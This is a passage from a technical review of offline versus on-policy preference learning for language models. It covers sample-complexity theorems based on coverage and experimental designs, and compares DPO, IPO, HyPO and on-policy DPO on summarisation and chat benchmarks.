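$$n\approx\max\left\{\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\;C_*(R)\right\},\qquad K\approx\log\frac R\varepsilon.$$

The short summary is right only while coverage is the larger of the two terms. Beyond that point, the usual $1/\varepsilon^2$ returns, but without coverage in front of it. For $R=10$ and a coverage of 22,000, the change comes at $\varepsilon\approx0.07$:

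| Error in the weights | On-policy, all rounds | Frozen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 100,000 | 2.2 million |
| 0.01 | about 7 million | 220 million |

The table leaves out large factors. With $d=100$, $\lambda=0.01$ and $\beta R=1$, the explicit factors in the theorem multiply the on-policy batch by about 28 million, before logarithms. The lower bound for frozen data has no comparable factor. The two theorems therefore prove a saving only when coverage is extremely poor and the required accuracy is very high. The worked examples suggest that the real saving begins under much less extreme conditions, but the theorems don't prove this.

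Kim and colleagues test the effect of label noise by replacing the judge with a reward model that outputs exact reward differences. The error then falls as $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$, until it reaches the reward model's own error.

The recursion also suggests how to divide a fixed number of labels among batches. To shrink the distance $r$ by a constant factor, a batch's size must be proportional to $C_*(r)/r^2$. With $C_*(r)=e^{2r}$, this ratio is about 880 at $r=5$, 7 at $r=1$, and 10,000 at $r=0.01$. Early batches must be large because coverage is poor, and late ones because there is more noise to average out relative to the remaining distance, but those in between can be small. Kim and colleagues prove that when coverage grows faster than quadratically with distance, such a schedule needs roughly as many comparisons in total as its first and last batches combined.

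### A sampler computed before training

An on-policy learner gets its labels later than a learner trained on frozen data, and its responses come from a different source. Kim and colleagues give a second algorithm that helps to separate the effects of these two differences by taking half of its pairs from a distribution chosen before training.

The idea comes from the theory of experimental design. A G-optimal design is a choice of measurements that minimizes the largest uncertainty about any prediction. In 1960, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved that, with $d$ features, some distribution over measurements keeps this uncertainty at $d$ or less, in suitable units, no matter how many measurements are possible.

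For comparisons, only the variation among responses to the same prompt matters, so Kim and colleagues build the design in two steps:

1. For each prompt, they compute the distribution over responses that minimises the largest uncertainty about any response relative to the average. They then subtract this average from the features.
2. They compute a second optimal design over all prompts and responses, using the centred features, and keep only the frequencies it gives to the prompts.

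The sampler draws a prompt with these frequencies and then two responses from that prompt's distribution. If $g$ denotes this sampler and $\tilde\phi$ the centred features, the result is

$$\tilde\phi(x,y)^\top V(g)^{-1}\,\tilde\phi(x,y)\;\le\;d^2\qquad\text{for every prompt and response}.$$

In the three-response example, the design gives each response a probability of one third, so about 44% of the pairs compare the third response with another, instead of 2%.

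The algorithm has two rounds. In each, half the pairs come from the design and half from the current policy, which is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the first round and the newly fitted policy in the second. With $\beta$ of order $1/R$ and $\varepsilon$ at most of order $1/d$, it needs about

$$n\approx\frac{dR^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

comparisons per round, where $\varepsilon$ is now the typical error in $w\cdot\phi$ under $\pi^*$. Neither $C_*(R)$ nor $\lambda$ appears.

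After the first round, the design bounds the error for every response, even those that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ almost never generates. The density ratio between the target and the fitted policy is then at most a constant, so in the second round, pairs from the fitted policy cover the target well.

The inequality for $\tilde\phi$ implies that the first-round error under $\pi^*$ is at most $d$ times the error the design controls. A single fixed batch from the design would therefore be enough, without a second round, given about $d^3R^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons. Labelling the updated policy's responses in a second round improves this bound by a factor of $d^2$, which is a useful gain but not one exponential in $R$. In this setting, the exponential dependence on $R$ comes from sampling the responses from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and a dataset fixed in advance can avoid it.

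For a language model, the design is mostly theoretical, because computing it exactly requires the features of every possible response to every prompt. Kim and colleagues leave open whether one can avoid solving a separate problem for each prompt. The chosen responses may also be strange and hard for judges to compare, since extreme features are the most informative.

### Someone still has to find the rare response

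The design assumes that the learner can produce any response it might query. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) drops this assumption. It counts reward queries, each of which returns a noisy reward for one response, separately from sampler calls, each of which returns a response and its features. The learner has no information about a response's features until the sampler produces it. The learner may collect data adaptively, and the sampler can draw from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ or from any policy $\pi_w$ in the class.

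They prove that poor coverage makes learning expensive even for this learner. Suppose rewards differ by at most 1, there are $Y$ possible responses and the largest density ratio of the target is at most $C_\infty$. For some problem, every algorithm that reliably finds a near-optimal policy needs either at least $Y/8$ reward queries or a number of sampler calls of order

$$\min\left\{e^{\beta^2d/2},\;e^{1/(2\beta)},\;C_\infty\right\}.$$

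With $\beta=0.05$ and $d=8{,}000$, the first two terms are both about 22,000. The alternative of $Y/8$ queries is hopeless for text.

The construction has one prompt and one hidden, high-reward response that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ rarely produces. The learner can sample from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ until the response appears, which takes about $C_\infty$ attempts. It can also try other policies in the class, but these are unlikely to produce the response unless their weights point almost exactly in the right direction. A blind search for that direction takes a number of attempts exponential in the dimension $d$. Until the hidden response appears, rewards for other responses help the learner little. An optimal design would avoid this search, but only because computing it requires the features of every response, including the hidden one.

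However, the number of labels does not have to grow with coverage. Foster and colleagues cite an earlier method, XPO, which adds an exploration bonus to DPO and needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels regardless of coverage. Ordinary online DPO can need at least the smaller of $C_\infty$ and $e^{1/\beta}$ labels even for moderate accuracy, because it collects labels only for responses that its policy generates. This agrees with the batch-size condition of Kim and colleagues.

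Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, keeps both costs under control. In its first phase, it draws many pairs from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ but requests labels only for pairs whose feature difference is unfamiliar, given the pairs already labelled. The number of such pairs is limited by $d$ and the required precision, however many pairs the algorithm draws. In the second phase, it repeatedly fits a reward, uses rejection sampling to turn draws from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ into draws from an improved policy, and requests labels for the results. Ignoring logarithms, and for rewards up to 1, it needs

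$$T_{\text{label}}\approx\frac{d^2}{\beta\min\{\varepsilon,\beta\}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad T_{\text{sample}}\approx\frac{C_\infty}{\beta^2}\,T_{\text{label}}^2$$

labels and sampler calls, respectively. With $d=100$, $\beta=0.2$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $C_\infty=60$, these are 5 million labels and about $4\times10^{16}$ sampler calls. The second figure is far too large to be practical, and Foster and colleagues ask whether the dependence can be improved. Generating one response from the final policy also takes about $C_\infty$ draws.

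The first phase is also relevant to frozen datasets because it uses features, not rewards, to choose which pairs to label, so a developer could run it before collecting any judgements. In the three-response example, 10,000 pairs from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ would include about 200 that compare the third response with another. Labelling those 200 would measure the third reward almost as well as labelling all 10,000. A developer with a weak reference policy and expensive judges could therefore spend extra money on sampling rather than labels.

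Changing the training loss to encourage exploration can't replace this selection in general. Foster and colleagues prove, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, that an algorithm can't be efficient in both labels and running time if it requests labels only for responses drawn from policies in the class. This holds even if the running time may grow exponentially in $1/\beta$. XPO is such an algorithm, so on some problems it must use a large amount of computation to keep the number of labels small.

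Better coverage of individual tokens can reduce the amount of sampling needed. The density ratio of a whole response is the product of its tokens' ratios, each conditioned on the preceding text, so it can be exponentially larger than any of them. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm that returns to partial responses and explores from there, and the amount of sampling it needs depends polynomially on the token-level ratio. The algorithm requires the target's token probabilities to have the same linear form as the policy class at every step, which a linear reward for the whole response doesn't guarantee.

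## Experiments with language models

Experiments that compare offline with online training often change the responses, the labels and the training method at once, so interpreting their results requires knowing what each experiment held fixed.

### Four losses on the same comparisons

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, varied the loss and kept the data the same. They trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries that human judges had compared. For each pair, let $z$ be the winner's log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ minus the loser's. DPO minimises the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-\beta z})$ and IPO a squared loss, here $(\beta z-1)^2$. Agarwal and colleagues also ran each loss without the reference probabilities, making four methods.

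At regular intervals over 20,000 training steps, Gemini 1.0 Ultra compared each policy's summaries with those of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. All four policies improved at first. The two trained with the squared loss then stayed near their best level, while the two trained with the logistic loss peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed. Keeping the reference probabilities gave consistently better summaries with the squared loss. With the logistic loss, it clearly helped only after about 5,000 steps, when both policies were already bad.

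DPO's logistic loss keeps falling as $z$ grows, so if each pair has a single label and the policy can memorise it, no finite $z$ is best. IPO's squared loss is lowest at $\beta z=1$ and rises beyond that. By the last training batch, $z$ averaged about 73 for DPO and 4.7 for IPO, which means that DPO had raised the winner's probability relative to the loser's by a typical factor of about $10^{32}$, and IPO by a factor of about 110. With DPO's $\beta$ of 0.1, a $z$ of 73 corresponds to a 99.9% probability that the judge would pick the same winner, far more certainty than one human choice can justify. The probabilities of winners and losers both fell, much more steeply under DPO, so the lost probability must have gone to summaries outside the dataset.

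A theorem by Agarwal and colleagues fits this pattern. Their bound on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$ contains the factor $e^{|z|}$, evaluated at the largest $|z|$, and is divided by the curvature of the loss. They report curvatures of 0.00066 for DPO and 2 for IPO. These are curvatures in $\beta z$, but the theorem uses curvatures in $z$, which would be about 0.0000066 and 0.5. The bound for DPO is uninformative by the end of training, although we can't predict a collapse from that alone.

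Since the model trained with the squared loss learned from the same comparisons without collapsing, missing information can't be the whole explanation. At least part of DPO's failure was algorithmic, in Huang and colleagues' terms. Some of it may be due to tuning. The learning rate rose for the first 2,000 steps and then stayed at its maximum, so the collapse began just as the rate peaked, and developers had already found in 2023 that DPO needs a low learning rate. Another concern is that the judge's instructions specified "very short and high quality summaries". DPO is prone to what *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) calls length explosion, and this judge would have penalised longer summaries even if they were otherwise good.

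### New responses and new labels together

Kim and colleagues compared DPO on fixed data with on-policy DPO, again on TL;DR. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, and a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia reward model replaced the human judge. In each of five rounds, the on-policy learner wrote two new summaries of every post, the reward model labelled them, and DPO updated the policy. The offline learner trained for five epochs (passes through the data) on the pairs from the first round. Both used $\beta=0.1$, and GPT-5 mini compared their summaries with those of the starting model.

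Averaged over five runs, on-policy DPO made large gains, while offline DPO levelled off early and got worse after its first epoch. Kim and colleagues say this confirms, under more controlled conditions, results that Guo and colleagues published in 2024.

But the on-policy learner had new responses and labels, and five times as many distinct pairs. The offline learner was trained on each pair five times, which gave it more opportunity to memorise the labels, and its decline resembles DPO's collapse in the T5 experiment. A stricter control would train the offline learner on five batches of different pairs from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, using each batch once. Both learners would then have the same total number of labels, as in the theoretical comparison of the two methods.

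Their chat experiment has more detailed results. It started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, took prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, and used the reward model ArmoRM to judge responses. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a model judge prefers a policy's responses to those of GPT-4 Turbo, and its length-controlled score adjusts for the judge's bias toward long responses.

| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
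|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 31.4% |
| DPO, fixed data, 3 epochs | 41.3% | 41.2% |
| DPO, new data, round 1 | 39.8% | 37.6% |
| DPO, new data, round 2 | 43.2% | 41.0% |
| DPO, new data, round 3 | 45.4% | 43.5% |
| Preference distillation, fixed data, 3 epochs | 36.5% | 37.0% |
| Preference distillation, new data, round 3 | 44.0% | 44.1% |

Offline DPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval by 9.3 points, compared with 13.5 for on-policy DPO, and it didn't collapse. The advantage of new data was therefore 4.2 points, or 2.4 without the length adjustment. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a single win rate can have a standard error of up to about 1.8 points, and the published table has no error bars. Results on other benchmarks were mixed. Offline DPO scored higher on the ARC science questions (65.6% against 64.5%), while on-policy DPO scored higher on the GSM8K mathematics problems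 (77.3% against 76.5%).

Preference distillation gives a cleaner comparison because it trains the policy to match the win rate that the reward model predicts for each pair, rather than a recorded winner. The labels therefore have no random noise, and both learners have the same target. New data still added 7.5 points to the length-controlled score, so noisy labels can't explain the gain. The remaining explanations are that the new responses were more informative or that there were more of them.

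In both experiments, the new labels were scores from a fixed reward model, and no person compared responses during training. The gains are therefore closer to those Swamy and colleagues found with an extra round of DPO than to those the theory predicts when the true judge answers new questions.

### How often the responses need refreshing

A developer can also vary how old the training responses are. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), the model that generates responses receives the latest weights only every $s$ training steps. With $s=1$, the responses always come from the current policy. If the generating model never receives new weights, training is offline. The DPO loss stays the same throughout, so this tests the effect of freshness more directly than comparing DPO with a different online algorithm.

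On mathematics problems and open-ended instructions, DPO with occasional updates did about as well as fully online DPO, and both did much better than offline DPO. The result fits the theory of coverage improvement, in which a few large batches from successively better policies are enough. It also suggests that the benefit of online training doesn't depend on every response coming from the latest policy. Since new responses also receive new scores, the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two.

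Comparisons between offline and online training can depend heavily on other settings. *Align2Speak* (2025) compares offline DPO with GRPO, an online reinforcement-learning method, on a text-to-speech model with 380 million parameters. The character error rate was 2.68% for the starting model, 0.89% after DPO and 0.56% after GRPO. When all three models used guidance, a technique that makes the output follow the text more closely, the rates were 0.57%, 0.55% and 0.53%, with confidence intervals much wider than the differences. GRPO still matched the target speaker's voice clearly better. But the two methods differed in both algorithm and training data, so even that advantage can't be attributed to data coverage alone.

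### Choosing which responses go into the pairs

Another approach is to vary the quality of the responses in a fixed dataset. *AIR* (2025) compared preference pairs whose preferred response scored at least 8 with pairs whose preferred response scored 6 or less, keeping the distribution of score gaps the same. DPO on the high-scoring pairs did 9.35 points better overall, with gains of 9.2 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 17.1 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests.

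Coverage is a natural explanation for why the results differed even though the quality gap was the same. A pair with scores of 9 and 7 has the same gap as a pair with scores of 3 and 1, but only the first pair gives information about responses that a good policy would write. The results also limit the claim in *Olmo 3* that the quality gap is what mainly matters.

The scores may partly reflect the prompts, though. Vague or overly hard prompts tend to produce low-scoring responses, so the high-scoring group may also have had better prompts. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) similarly argues that better instructions produce more strong responses and fewer very poor ones, which improves coverage without changing the sampling model.

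*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) includes a theorem that if a high-quality response is missing from the data, DPO receives no signal to move towards it. Shared features can weaken this conclusion, as in the earlier example where comparisons of two responses revealed the reward of a third. For a language model, how much they weaken it depends on how well the network can infer the quality of unseen responses from features they share with the recorded ones.

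*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) keeps the prompts and the sampling model fixed and varies only how the pairs are chosen. A reward model scores many responses to each prompt, and the paper selects seven: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. Pairing these in every possible way gives 21 datasets, each used to train a DPO policy. The usual practice of pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest gave worse results as the number of samples grew. Choosing a rejected response about two standard deviations below the mean worked better.

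The decline is the opposite of what better coverage of good responses should produce, because the best of many samples should be better than the best of a few. The decline has at least two possible causes. A pair with a very large quality gap provides little information, since almost any reward model would rank it correctly. The highest-scoring of many samples is also more likely to be a response that the reward model overrates, as with best-of-$N$ sampling.

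### Two results from 2024

Song and colleagues tested HyPO, which adds a KL penalty to DPO and estimates the penalty from new, unlabelled responses. They trained two Pythia models on TL;DR for one epoch, with three random seeds, and used GPT-4 to judge the summaries. The brackets give standard deviations.

| Parameters | Method | Win rate | Reward-model score | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ |
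|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% (2.5) | 0.16 (0.05) | 44.9 (1.3) |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% (2.4) | 0.37 (0.05) | 27.1 (2.3) |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% (0.4) | 2.43 (0.10) | 69.0 (3.1) |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% (1.9) | 2.51 (0.13) | 49.0 (4.2) |

Both methods used the same labels and prompts, so the gain came from controlling the policy. This supports the theoretical claim that DPO's loss doesn't keep the policy close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. HyPO also drifted less than DPO in a separate five-epoch run with the larger model. For that model, however, the two methods had almost the same reward-model scores, although GPT-4 preferred HyPO's summaries by six points.

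In a chat experiment, only the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct were trained. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 26.0% before training, 28.4% with DPO and 30.7% with HyPO. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations scored out of 10, the score was 8.10 before training, 7.75 with DPO and 8.09 with HyPO.

Huang and colleagues found that χPO also beat DPO on TL;DR, using the same comparisons and no new responses. The gap was largest when $\beta$ was small or training lasted more epochs, the conditions in which a KL penalty offers the least protection. In the later T5 experiment, the squared loss, a simpler remedy, also prevented the collapse without new data.

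### What the KL figures imply about coverage

The KL divergences in Song and colleagues' results also tell us something about coverage. Since the KL divergence is the mean logarithm of the density ratio, Jensen's inequality gives

$$C^\pi\;\ge\;e^{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

For the smaller model, this makes $C^\pi$ at least $6\times10^{11}$ for the HyPO policy and $3\times10^{19}$ for the DPO policy. A guarantee that requires a number of comparisons proportional to $C^\pi$ is useless for either policy, yet GPT-4 preferred HyPO's summaries almost half the time. Training must therefore generalise through features that responses share, and density-ratio coverage can't explain how well it generalises.

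The true values could be far larger. If the log density ratio were normally distributed for a single prompt, its variance would be twice its mean, because the reference probabilities sum to one. With a mean of 27, $C^\pi$ would be $e^{54}$, or about $3\times10^{23}$. Most of that average would come from responses whose log-ratio is near 81, more than seven standard deviations above the mean. No feasible sample would include such a response, so the sample average would badly underestimate $C^\pi$.

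The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so a divergence of 27 corresponds to about half a unit per token, which means each token's probability typically changes by a factor of 1.7. Small changes per token can thus multiply into a huge probability ratio for the whole response. Feature coverage would be more informative, but none of these experiments measured it, and a network's features change during training.

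### Other explanations for a gain from new data

Results from model judges are harder to interpret because the judges can share the preferences of the training signal. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback, and a version of GPT-4 is also the judge in AlpacaEval 2.0. A policy that learns GPT-4's preferences can therefore score well on AlpacaEval 2.0 even if people don't share them. In the TL;DR experiment by Kim and colleagues, GPT-5 mini provided a check separate from the reward model used for training.

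*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that in 20–30% of pairs in popular datasets, a reward model scores the response the judge rejected at least as high as the one the judge chose. The paper recommends removing these pairs as noise. But under the Bradley–Terry model, a learner can estimate the size of a reward gap only if the lower-reward response is sometimes preferred. Removing the pairs could therefore improve the rankings but encourage the kind of overconfidence seen in the T5 experiment.

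When judges have different tastes, new data can change DPO's target policy. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example with full coverage and unlimited comparisons in which raising one response's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of two others. On-policy training changes these shares in every round, so it may produce a different policy from offline training because the target has changed, even if the offline data contained all the information needed.

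The choice of offline method matters too. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that a loss without DPO's weaknesses might close some of the gap between offline and online training. The success of the squared loss makes this plausible, but the on-policy experiments above used DPO or reward distillation as their offline baselines.

In 2024, Xu and colleagues found that well-tuned PPO beat DPO across dialogue and coding tasks, but this comparison changes the reward model, the responses and the optimiser all at once. On the reward model alone, *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) cites a finding by Lin and colleagues that DPO's implicit reward can be up to 7% less accurate than an explicit reward model on unfamiliar data. Tajwar and colleagues compared many methods in 2024 and found that sampling from the current policy generally helped, as did losses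 that actively lower the probability of poor responses.

In the most direct test of coverage, also from 2024, Tang and colleagues trained an offline learner on a shuffled copy of the responses that an online learner had generated during training, including the later, better ones. If online training works only because it produces better data, the offline learner should have caught up, but it still did worse. They concluded that neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data could explain the gap by itself. The order of the training data may matter, which the theorems leave out because they assume exact minimisation of the loss.
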